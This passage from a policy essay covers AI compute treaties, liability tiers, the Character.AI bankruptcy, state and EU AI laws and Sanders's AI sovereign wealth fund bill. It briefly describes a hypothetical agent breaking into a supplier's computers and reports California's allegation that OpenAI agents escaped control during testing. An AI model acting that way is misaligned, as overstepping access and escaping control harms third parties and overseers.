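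Whether 98.5 per cent is enough depends on what someone could do with the remaining 1.5 per cent. Suppose China had chips equivalent to a million H100s and hid the equivalent of 15,000. If they ran at 40 per cent of Aguirre's rough figure for a chip's speed, they would perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 116 days. This is consistent with what Anthropic disclosed about most of its 2026 models. backslashN made a similar point about Plan A, which would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training needs so little computation, a small hidden cluster could use those algorithms too.

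Hiding 15,000 chips would not be easy, however, because they would need fast connections, a large supply of electricity and staff who kept the secret. Scher and colleagues would look for hidden chips by tracking supply chains and power consumption, inspecting sites at short notice and protecting whistleblowers. They would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips working at full speed for a year would perform about 5 × 10^23 operations, half their limit for training.

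Inspectors with enough access to see what a data centre is doing might also learn military or commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could expose sensitive information, create some openings for authoritarian governments and give up the American lead in AI. They still prefer it to a race that they believe could end in extinction. Giving up the lead may be the hardest term for the American president to accept, because he boasts of leading China "by a lot".

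Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions anyway, and he supports bills to tighten controls on chips. Aguirre would also use export controls, but to press countries to join a treaty, since those that refused would lose access to advanced hardware. That threat would stop working on China if it no longer needed foreign chips. Inspections would also fail if dangerous training no longer required a large cluster. Axios reported that the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, hopes to delay superintelligence until 2040. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, inspectors would have to look for clusters a thirty-sixth of today's size by the end of 2028, more than a decade before that delay was due to end.

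## Legal duties for AI companies and their executives

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for laws that make companies test their AI systems, explain failures and pay for the damage. These laws would cover products already on sale, most of which a ban on superintelligence would not affect. In the poll that accompanied the Declaration, 72 per cent of likely voters thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms, slightly more than wanted superintelligence prohibited.

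In *The AI Roadmap*, the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer technology, argues that AI companies owe the public a duty of care, which should grow as a technology shapes more people's lives. Ordinary injury law already applies to these companies, so the Center's claim that they face "few if any consequences" for harm is a little overstated. The dispute is mostly about how much an injured person has to prove and whether anyone can pay the damages.

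### Negligence, strict liability and joint liability

Under the law of negligence, a company must pay for injuries caused by its failure to take reasonable care. For example, the maker of a program that reads medical scans would be negligent if it ignored repeated reports that the program missed a certain kind of tumour, and a patient's cancer went untreated as a result. If the maker had tested the program thoroughly and nobody could have foreseen the error, the patient would lose her case.

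Under strict liability, a person is liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for any injuries if it escapes, however good the cage was. American courts apply the same rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

When several parties cause the same harm, joint and several liability lets the victims collect full damages from any one of them. Suppose a start-up builds a payments agent on a large laboratory's model, a bank deploys it, and the agent sends $10 million of customers' money to fraudsters. If all three are liable and the start-up has only $1 million, the customers can still collect the full $10 million from the laboratory or the bank, which must then try to recover the others' shares.

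Companies have tried to avoid these duties by blaming their AI systems. According to Unmitigated Risk's *The AI Paradox*, Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount that did not exist, was a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal called the defence "remarkable" and made the airline pay. A harder question in the United States is whether software counts as a product, which would let people sue over a defective design. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* cites claims against Snap over a filter that showed users how fast they were moving and led to car crashes. In 2025 a federal judge let Megan Garcia bring product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's death.

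### Liability that grows with autonomy, generality and intelligence

In his 2025 essay, Anthony Aguirre proposes reserving the harshest liability for AI systems that are strong in all of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks without much human oversight, in generality if it can do many things it was not specifically trained for, and in intelligence if it matches human experts. The law would treat such a system as abnormally dangerous, like a shipment of explosives, and hold its developer strictly, jointly and severally liable.

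A developer could qualify for a "safe harbour", and face only ordinary fault-based liability, by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. It would usually show this through a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low, which an agency or accredited auditor would have to approve. Regulation would tighten in the same steps as liability.

| Strong in | Before training | Before release | Liability |
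|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | Fault-based |
| One property | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on use | Fault-based |
| Two properties | Registration | Safety case and independent audits | Fault-based |
| All three | Government approval of a safety plan | Safety case, guaranteed limits on risk and a permanent kill switch | Strict, joint and several |

One example is a tool that marks possible tumours on scans and leaves the diagnosis to a radiologist. It may match experts, but it does only one job and takes no action, so it is strong in one property. Its maker could train it freely but might need approval to sell it, as medical device makers often do already. A patient whose tumour it missed would have to show that the maker was at fault.

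Suppose a company called Larkfield sells an agent that answers a firm's emails, keeps its accounts, and writes and runs code for days without supervision, all to an expert standard. The agent is highly autonomous, general and capable. Larkfield would need approval before training it, and before release would have to show that people could control it and that criminals could not easily misuse it. If the agent broke into a supplier's computers to find a missing invoice, Larkfield would have to pay for the damage even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

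Larkfield could avoid this by confining the agent to bookkeeping, or by making it wait for a person's approval at each step. The approval requirement would count only if customers could not easily remove it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) supports this part of the scheme by treating autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. It proposes that third parties issue "autonomy certificates", so a developer could sell the same model with more or less freedom to act.

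However, the scheme has a loophole because Aguirre also offers a safe harbour to models that use little computation, with a threshold of at most a tenth of his caps. The threshold could therefore be as high as 10^26 training operations, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, according to Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. At that level, developers of some of the most capable agents on the market might avoid strict liability just by providing a credible estimate of the computation used. Legislators would have to set the threshold much lower or drop the safe harbour.

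*A Better Path for AI* keeps the 2025 plan's liability rules and graded oversight under new names. The launch text on Donline's blog calls them an "autonomy-responsibility framework" and a "tiered assurance system". The first name emphasizes autonomy. Under the 2025 plan, liability jumps only when a system acquires the third property. If responsibility instead rose steadily with autonomy, developers would have a reason to keep people involved at every level. But autonomy is a poor guide to some dangers. Aguirre notes that an AI with expert knowledge of virology might need strict oversight even if it were narrow and passive.

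### When the harm is larger than the company

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a firm's system has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year. If the firm has $100 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected cost is $100 million a year. Other people bear the remaining $900 million, even under strict liability.

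This affects what the firm is willing to spend on safety. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk saves society $500 million a year but saves the firm only $50 million. A firm that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy. If the firm had to insure against the full $1 trillion, an insurer would charge at least $1 billion a year, or about $500 million with the safeguard, so the firm would save money by buying the safeguard. But an insurer would be hard to find. In 2025 the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurance companies, was less than $1 trillion, and nobody has the accident records needed to set a reliable price. American nuclear operators face a similar problem. Each buys about $500 million of private cover, they share the cost of a larger accident, and federal law caps their total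 liability at roughly $16 billion. A cap of that size would leave more than 98 per cent of a $1 trillion loss uncovered.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* that liability may be the best tool for shaping developers' decisions. He has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. If the firm above averaged one such near miss every ten years, a court would need to award $9 billion in punitive damages each time to make it bear the missing $900 million a year. But the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, $9 billion would be 900 times the actual harm.

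Aguirre wants to start with liability because legislators can clarify it quickly, whereas the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. He concludes that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks, and would follow it with licensing. Until then, judges could order a company to stop activities that endangered the public.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

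A company can run out of money long before anyone suffers a trillion-dollar loss. Several families sued Character.AI, a service for creating and talking to chatbots, after teenagers who used it killed or harmed themselves. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

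The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, but its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

The amount of money left matters more to the families than the cause of the bankruptcy. Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits, and people with injury claims usually have to share what remains after secured lenders are paid. If $50 million remained to cover $50 million of ordinary debts and $200 million of damages, everyone would get 20 cents on the dollar. The company did not explain in its early filings how it would treat injury claims. The winning bid for the platform in December was more than $32 million,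 subject to court approval, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

Joint liability can help in such a case. Garcia also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Regulators have also tried to ensure that the duties remain in force after the company is gone. In October, dozens of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, as Bot Mutiny reported in *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

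### Criminal penalties for executives

Criminal penalties can deter executives when the risk of company failure does not, because executives may keep years of salary after a failure but cannot insure themselves against prison. The Declaration calls for criminal penalties for some executives but does not specify whether they must have known about the danger. Aguirre would make executives and board members personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and would reserve criminal penalties for the worst cases. He thinks that without personal liability, lawsuits would take years and end in fines too small to matter to these companies.

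US food and drug law is already stricter than Aguirre's proposal. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse because he had the authority to fix the problem. His fine was only $250. A similar rule for AI would stop executives from protecting themselves by avoiding bad news, but long prison sentences would be hard to justify for an honest mistake. Aguirre's proposal is fairer to executives, but prosecutors would find violations harder to prove.

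None of the main state laws on advanced AI includes such a crime, though prosecutors can use general criminal law. In spring 2026, Florida opened what the Future of Life Institute called the first criminal investigation of an AI company.

### AI as doctor, lawyer or adviser

Professionals such as lawyers and financial advisers often owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means putting the client's interests before their own. Suppose a chatbot recommends an investment fund whose manager pays the chatbot's maker a commission. A human adviser who hid that payment could lose her licence, but the AI company may be able to claim that it only provides information. The Declaration would require the company to disclose the conflict of interest. Aguirre goes further and wants AI assistants in general to be loyal to their users.

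The Declaration also rejects legal personhood for AI, so a company or a human professional would have to bear these duties. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) favours a human signature on medical, judicial and safety-critical engineering decisions wherever the rules require an answerable person, provided the signer has real control. A doctor who approves 300 AI diagnoses a day would take the blame for errors they had no time to catch.

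Loyalty is also hard to define when a user wants conflicting things. *Whose Ally Is Your Agent* (Schrage, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books an impulsive meeting, which serves the user's impulsive self at the expense of her strategic self. Human professions handle such conflicts differently. A lawyer usually follows instructions, but a doctor can refuse to prescribe a harmful drug. An AI that does both jobs would need a way to determine which rule applies. Another of the Declaration's demands, mandated reporting, could require a chatbot therapist to alert the authorities to suspected child abuse. That protects children, but software would have to monitor millions of private conversations for signs of a crime, which is hard to reconcile with the Declaration's principle of psychological privacy.

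### The law by late 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The fine is at most $1 million per violation. When the legislature passed the act, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* noted that California would be the first state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI.

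New York's legislature tried to go further. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have required developers to hold back unreasonably risky models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this duty and brought the law close to California's. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

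JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Illinois is the only state that requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo yearly audits by independent third parties and publish the results. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for companies with billions of dollars in revenue, so the audits probably matter more for the information they reveal than for the threat of a fine.

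The EU's AI Act is broader and allows much larger fines. It bans some uses of AI, regulates high-risk ones, and requires developers of the most powerful general models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules on general models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. Aguirre objects that enforcement against US companies is weak, that military AI is exempt, and that the Act does not class superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

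A separate EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. In technically complex cases a court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm. People whose injuries emerge slowly will have up to 25 years to sue.

| Demand | Closest law by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
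| No blaming the AI | California bars the defence that an AI acted on its own | Met in California |
| Liability for defects | EU directive; US courts decide case by case | Partly met |
| Time limits that allow for slow harms | EU directive | Met in the EU only |
| Criminal penalties for executives | General criminal law only | Absent |
| Testing before release | EU rules for powerful models; US states mostly require disclosure | Partly met |
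| Independent oversight | Yearly audits in Illinois; regulators in the EU | Partly met |
| Explaining failures | Incident reports in California and the EU, and soon New York | Partly met |
| Professional loyalty | California bars AI from posing as a licensed health professional; Illinois bans AI therapy | Mostly absent |
| Strict liability for general autonomous agents (Aguirre) | None | Absent |

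### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, using the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is close to arguing negligence and suggests that a regulator doesn't always need strict liability to bring a serious case.

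The suit also shows how little the public may learn about failures. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He also accuses the company of withholding details from his investigators. OpenAI says that the July incident did not affect customer data and that it is isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. No court has ruled on the allegations.

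Bonta is asking the court to order the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, to stop the conduct, surrender any profits from it, and each pay $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted every misleading message to the public as a violation, which could raise the total to hundreds of millions of dollars. Orders to stop the conduct could matter more than either sum because they could change how OpenAI tests its models before anyone is hurt.

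### Objections and replies

Start-ups worry about legal bills that a large company could easily absorb. The Center for Humane Technology, in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, replies that a good law would protect developers from meritless suits, and that liability would create a market for companies that audit and monitor AI. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Declaration has no such threshold, and it covers deployers as well as developers. A dentist who put a chatbot on her website could therefore be liable for its mistakes, and with joint liability she might have to pay the developer's share too. Aguirre proposes rules for companies that create or host models, not for end users, but a law would still have to define whether the dentist counts as a host or an end user.

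Testing can also delay products that would save lives. Aguirre replies that aviation and medicine have thrived under regulators, and his plan leaves most narrow tools under ordinary liability. That answer is reasonable for the scan-reading tool but weaker for the Declaration's demand that companies test chatbots as they do drugs, because drug trials take years and a company may replace its chatbot within months. A short standard test for known dangers, repeated whenever the model changed, would be more practical, though it would miss harms that develop slowly.

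Proving what caused an injury may be the hardest problem. A teenager's suicide can have many causes, and strict liability would not help a family that could not show the chatbot was one of them. Software is also becoming harder to trace to a person. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes how AI agents at the company StrongDM wrote and tested code that no human had reviewed. Under joint liability, victims do not have to work out each company's share of the blame, and the EU's presumptions can help them prove the rest of their case. Requiring companies to keep records of what their agents did would help in every case, including those where the company was not at fault.

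In the United States, many companies would prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. They have a point, since California generally allows 15 days to report an incident and New York will allow 72 hours. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But Congress has been reluctant to override state laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a result the Future of Life Institute celebrated. A federal law with equally strong duties would address the companies' complaint, but one that only cancelled state laws would remove most of the American protections in the table.

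## Transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund

Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would tax large AI companies by making each one issue new stock and give it to a federal sovereign wealth fund until the fund owned half the company. A seven-member commission would vote the shares, and Congress could spend the income on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. The idea of collecting such a tax in stock came from law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. Their article, *Sharing the Algorithm*, did not propose giving the public a controlling stake.

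### Which companies would pay

A company qualifies once its annual sales from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics exceed $200 million, even if it loses money. Companies under common control count as one, so a group can't stay below the threshold by splitting its sales among subsidiaries.

"AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold at which the later Sanders–Casar bill would pause development. The Treasury would adjust this threshold every year, lowering it as algorithms became more efficient. Annual adjustment avoids the main weakness of Anthony Aguirre's fixed cap, but developers could not be sure which models would count a year later.

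The other categories have no such threshold and are much broader. A data centre counts if it runs AI models at scale. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very dense server racks or liquid cooling, as some cryptocurrency mines do. Computing infrastructure includes the chips, computers and networking equipment that go into AI data centres. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, a critique from a free-market think tank, predicts that the bill will cover Dell, IBM, Tesla, Nvidia and Waymo. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) adds Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX.

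The tax applies at the full rate as soon as a company's AI sales cross the threshold. Suppose a robotics company worth $4 billion has $195 million in AI sales. If it accepts another $10 million order, its owners lose half the company, or about $2 billion, so they would be better off turning the order down. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention graduated rates as an option, which would soften this effect, but the bill does not use them.

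### Issuing the new shares

A company would have to pay the tax in new shares, not existing ones. It would issue them in every class, in the proportions already outstanding, until the Treasury held 50 per cent. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary AI company, is worth $100 billion and has 100 million shares, each worth $1,000. It issues another 100 million to the fund. The company is still worth $100 billion, but each share is now worth $500. An investor who held 10 million shares still has them, but her stake has shrunk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, and from $10 billion to $5 billion.

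A company would also have to give the fund one new share for every share it issued later, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax. The rule covers shares owed to employees under grants made before the bill became law. Suppose Larkfield sells new shares to raise $10 billion for a data centre. It must give the fund as many shares as it sells, so the share price falls to $450. The existing private shareholders lose $5 billion, which the fund gains. Those shareholders break even only if the data centre adds $20 billion to Larkfield's value.

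The matching rule keeps a company from shrinking the public's stake by issuing more shares to everyone else, but it also amounts to a continuing tax on raising money from new investors. Giving the fund the right to buy half of each new issue at the market price would protect its stake without this tax, although the fund would need cash to buy the shares.

### Separation, relocation and penalties

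The tax would take effect 90 days after the bill became law. By then, companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from their AI business, so that the public received a stake only in the AI business. Companies that qualified later would have 90 days from the date they qualified. The separated AI company could not lend to companies in other lines of business, own part of them, share directors or officers with them, or form joint ventures with them. Those companies could not own the AI company either. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the separation.

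Alphabet could therefore no longer own Google DeepMind. Read literally, the rule might also force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI. Ninety days is very little time for this. After AT&T agreed in January 1982 to break itself up, it took almost two years to do so, though its local telephone companies were already separate subsidiaries. Google uses the same AI models in its search engine, email and advertising. Axios compares the line between AI and non-AI business to the one between online and offline business in 1998, which soon blurred.

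To stop companies from moving abroad to avoid the tax, the bill would treat a foreign company as American if it took over an AI company whose former shareholders then owned more than half of the foreign company's stock. The same would apply if managers ran the group mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income was there. A group with substantial business in its new home country would be exempt. These rules would cover an existing company that moved only its legal home, but they would not stop founders from starting a new AI company in London or Toronto. The bill's definition of a qualifying company does not mention nationality, but the United States could hardly force a company with no American assets to issue shares.

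A company that underpaid would owe 60 per cent of its stock instead of 50. Larkfield would then have to issue 150 million new shares, and the investor's original 10 per cent would become 4 per cent. The penalty for not filing a return would be $1 million, which is trivial for companies of this size. To help the tax authorities find companies that did not come forward, businesses that bought more than $25 million of AI products or services in a year would have to name the sellers, according to Sanders's summary of the bill.

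### Whether collective work creates a claim to ownership

In a New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that companies built AI out of humanity's books, songs, computer code, research and conversations, mostly without asking or paying. He quotes Sam Altman as saying that AI models learned from humanity's "collective experience, knowledge". Sanders concludes that everyone should benefit because everyone contributed. The bill calls AI a "public resource".

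This origin is a weak basis for ownership. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objects that houses, phones and refrigerators also depend on knowledge that earlier people accumulated, so the argument could justify confiscating almost anything. Bearer-Friend and Polcz have a partial answer. Unlike refrigerator makers, AI companies copied millions of particular works and use them to make products that compete with the people who created them.

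But AI needs chips and engineers as much as data, so the importance of the data does not justify giving the public 50 per cent of the stock rather than 5 or 90. Nor does it justify giving the money only to Americans, since the companies used humanity's knowledge and Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity. The argument also applies poorly to much of the fund. In June the Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI were worth $1 trillion each, half of their stock would provide only $1 trillion of the $7 trillion that Sanders expects. Much of the rest would have to come from suppliers such as Nvidia, whose chips are not made from people's writing.

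The Volokh Conspiracy recommends copyright lawsuits to get people paid if companies used their work without permission, and points out that Sanders's fund wouldn't specifically benefit those people. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that nobody could organise payments on this scale. A band can record someone else's song for a fixed royalty because the music industry keeps track of who owns what. Nobody keeps a register of everyone who wrote a Reddit post or filmed a YouTube video, and most of these people would receive very little. Royalties also wouldn't help a truck driver who lost his job to AI.

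Shares can serve as compensation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a settlement that gave a 23 per cent stake in Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, to the people the company had harmed. Sanders's bill, by contrast, would pay a novelist whose books trained a model the same amount as someone who had never written anything, though the novelist could still sue.

Governments can justify an ordinary tax without a theory about who created AI. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* describes taxation as the standard way to share private rewards with the society that made them possible. It mentions Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres use, and a tax on tokens, the small units of text that models process. Bearer-Friend and Polcz object that an income tax raises nothing until a company makes a profit, whereas a tax in stock gives the public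 its share immediately. They are right about income taxes, but taxes on energy or tokens could also raise money before a company makes a profit. Humanity's contribution to AI is a good reason for the public to receive something from it, but the case for taking half the stock has to rest mainly on Sanders's other aim of giving the public votes inside the companies.

### What the fund could pay

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 per cent annual payout could provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America. A payout of that size from a $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. Valuing half the stock at $7 trillion implies that the AI businesses are worth $14 trillion in total.

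Nobody would have a legal right to that money. The bill only authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, less running costs, and Congress would decide how much went to direct payments and how much to housing or schools. The money would still have a stated purpose, whereas income from the government's existing shareholdings has no specific use defined in advance (Fortune, 2026).

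The 5 per cent applies to the average of the fund's month-end values over the year. For companies without a market price, the Treasury would use a recent transaction, an appraisal or another reasonable method. If all values halved midway through a year, the payout would fall to about $262 billion that year and $175 billion the next. Many university endowments average over several years to make cuts more gradual.

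The source of the cash is less clear. Sanders told reporters it would come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Cameron points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) that even profitable technology companies pay out little because they prefer to reinvest. He says the promised 5 per cent is roughly ten times the usual dividend yield of technology stocks, which implies a usual yield of about 0.5 per cent.

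| Value of the fund | Share paid out each year | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion | 5% | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| $3.5 trillion | 5% | $175 billion | $515 |
| $7 trillion | 0.5% | $35 billion | $103 |
| $3.5 trillion | 0.5% | $17.5 billion | $51 |

The companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends to give the fund $350 billion, because private investors would own the other half of the stock. The companies would have to take that money from their spending on data centres and research, or borrow it.

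Sources differ on whether the bill would also let the fund sell shares. Roll Call and Axios both write that it would not, but the bill only bars payouts that "require" a sale, which seems to let the commission sell by choice. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, expect the fund to sell shares regularly without losing influence over the companies. This is hard to believe, because selling 5 per cent of its remaining shares each year would cut the fund's stake in each company from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent within ten years. They also suggest borrowing against the shares, which would let the public keep its votes. But the fund would have to pay interest, and a fall in share prices could leave it with debts it could not cover.

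Cameron concludes that the government can keep its shares for their votes or sell them for cash, but cannot keep doing both. He is right about companies that pay no dividends. A mature AI company might pay large dividends, but voters would have to wait for them.

Sanders answered fears of a crash by telling reporters, "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). The government would have paid nothing for the stock, so it could not lose a purchase price, but families and schools that had come to rely on the payments would still lose them. R Street expects that politicians would then feel pressure to rescue the companies. The bill forbids bailouts from the fund, but Congress could use other money. In 2008 it funded a rescue of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, although their securities stated that the government did not guarantee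 them.

### Tax or taking

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. If the courts decided that the bill was a taking, the government would owe the companies' shareholders about $7 trillion, roughly what it spends in a year. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that the bill is obviously a taking, because Sanders wants control of the companies as well as revenue, and calling a confiscation a tax does not change what it is. The Supreme Court has found a taking even when New York made a building owner accept a cable company's box on her roof.

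Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on Congress's power to tax, which lets it collect property for the general welfare without paying for it. A tax does not have to be in cash. In *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to tax oyster packers in empty shells, which the state wanted for its oyster beds. But the court called shells ordinary articles of commerce, and shells are interchangeable. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that the biggest hurdle is whether stock is interchangeable enough to be taxed this way. An owner can sell a few shares of a listed company in seconds, so they are close to cash, but half the votes in OpenAI would be much harder to replace.

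They also argue that issuing new shares only dilutes the existing ones and does not confiscate them. That distinction may matter in court, but the Larkfield investor loses $5 billion in either case.

The tax scholar Glogower (2024) gives three signs that a measure is a taking: it singles out an individual, it targets a particular piece of property, or it collects money for a particular public purpose. Sanders's tax would apply to a whole class of companies, which helps his case, but it would also demand one kind of property and place it in a dedicated fund. A tax at a much lower rate, payable in non-voting shares or cash, would be easier to defend but would give up most of the control Sanders wants.

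### Direct taxes and Moore v. United States

Even if the courts accepted the measure as a tax, they might class it as a direct tax on something other than income. Mayer Brown's *US Supreme Court Decision Alert* (2024) explains that the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population, and that the Sixteenth Amendment exempts taxes on income. Mississippi has less than 1 per cent of the US population, so its share of a $7 trillion tax would be about $60 billion, even if no AI company was based there. Glogower calls this apportionment "impracticable or impossible" for a tax today, though he thinks modern courts have given the rule too much importance.

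The bill calls its tax an excise on "systemically important AI activity", probably because an excise on an activity does not need apportionment. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on corporations as an excise on doing business in corporate form. The companies would argue that a tax of half their stock falls on property, whatever it is called. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that their own version is likely to look like a property tax in economic effect.

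*Moore v. United States* (2024) left open whether Congress can tax gains that nobody has received (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The case concerned a one-time tax that Congress imposed in 2017 on Americans who owned shares in certain foreign companies, based on profits that the companies had earned but never paid out. A couple objected that they had not received any income. The Supreme Court upheld the tax by 7 votes to 2, because the company had received the income and Congress could treat it as the shareholders'. The decision also leaves open whether a wealth tax could be constitutional, according to EY's *U.S. Supreme Court holds mandatory repatriation tax is constitutional* (2024).

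*Moore* gives Sanders little help, because the companies in that case had profits to tax. Larkfield would owe half its stock even if it had never made a profit, so the tax would be hard to defend as an income tax. Four of the nine justices also said, in separate opinions, that the Sixteenth Amendment covers only gains that someone has received. Supporters of the bill would probably have to win by arguing that it imposes an excise.

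### Investment, savers and relocation

Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax would reduce investment in AI, since investors would own less of what they paid for. They expect the boom to withstand it and consider the lost investment small beside the harm AI is doing. But they were judging a tax that takes a minority stake, and Sanders's higher rate and matching rule would discourage investors more. The forced separation would reduce investment further because, as R Street points out, large technology companies use profits from their other businesses to develop AI. A separated laboratory would lose that support and have to raise more money from outsiders, which the matching rule makes expensive. However, R Street is wrong that the bill taxes gross receipts and would leave laboratories with less money to reinvest. Receipts determine which companies must pay, but the companies would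 pay in stock.

Axios asks whether the bill would take money from the ordinary Americans it is supposed to help, since pension funds and retirement accounts hold shares in these companies. If a retired teacher had $100,000 in an index fund, with a fifth of it in AI businesses, she would lose about $10,000. The public fund would take almost ten years to repay her at $1,030 a year, and almost a century at $103 a year. Supporters can reply that most people would lose much less than she would, because the richest tenth of American households own most household-held stock. This is a good reply if the payments come close to the promised rate.

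The Center Square reports that some policy analysts expect the bill to drive AI companies offshore and put American ones at a disadvantage. The anti-inversion rules partly address this, and the largest companies would find it difficult to leave their staff, customers and data centres behind. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that made rapid progress in an economy where the state has a larger role in private firms. But the Chinese state did not take half of DeepSeek's stock, so the example is weak evidence of how investors would react to a tax like this one.

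### The comparison with oil funds

Sanders presents his fund as a version of Norway's and Alaska's oil funds. Critics such as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reply that those governments began with something they already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). R Street adds that oil is already in the ground, whereas someone has to create an AI system and may not bother if the government will take half of it. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, notes that Sanders strongly opposes the drilling that pays for both funds. Sanders answers that knowledge is a public resource too, and worth far more than oil. But knowledge, unlike oil, isn't used up, since a book is still available to everyone else after a company trains a model on it.

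Norway's oil tax is a better precedent for Sanders than its state ownership of oil. Norway taxes private oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, and they still invest, partly because they can deduct their costs. The state in effect bears most of the expense of a failed well and takes most of the profit from a successful one. Sanders's fund would take half the value of AI companies without paying half the cost of building them. A tax on unusually high profits that also shared losses would be closer to the Norwegian model and would discourage investment less.

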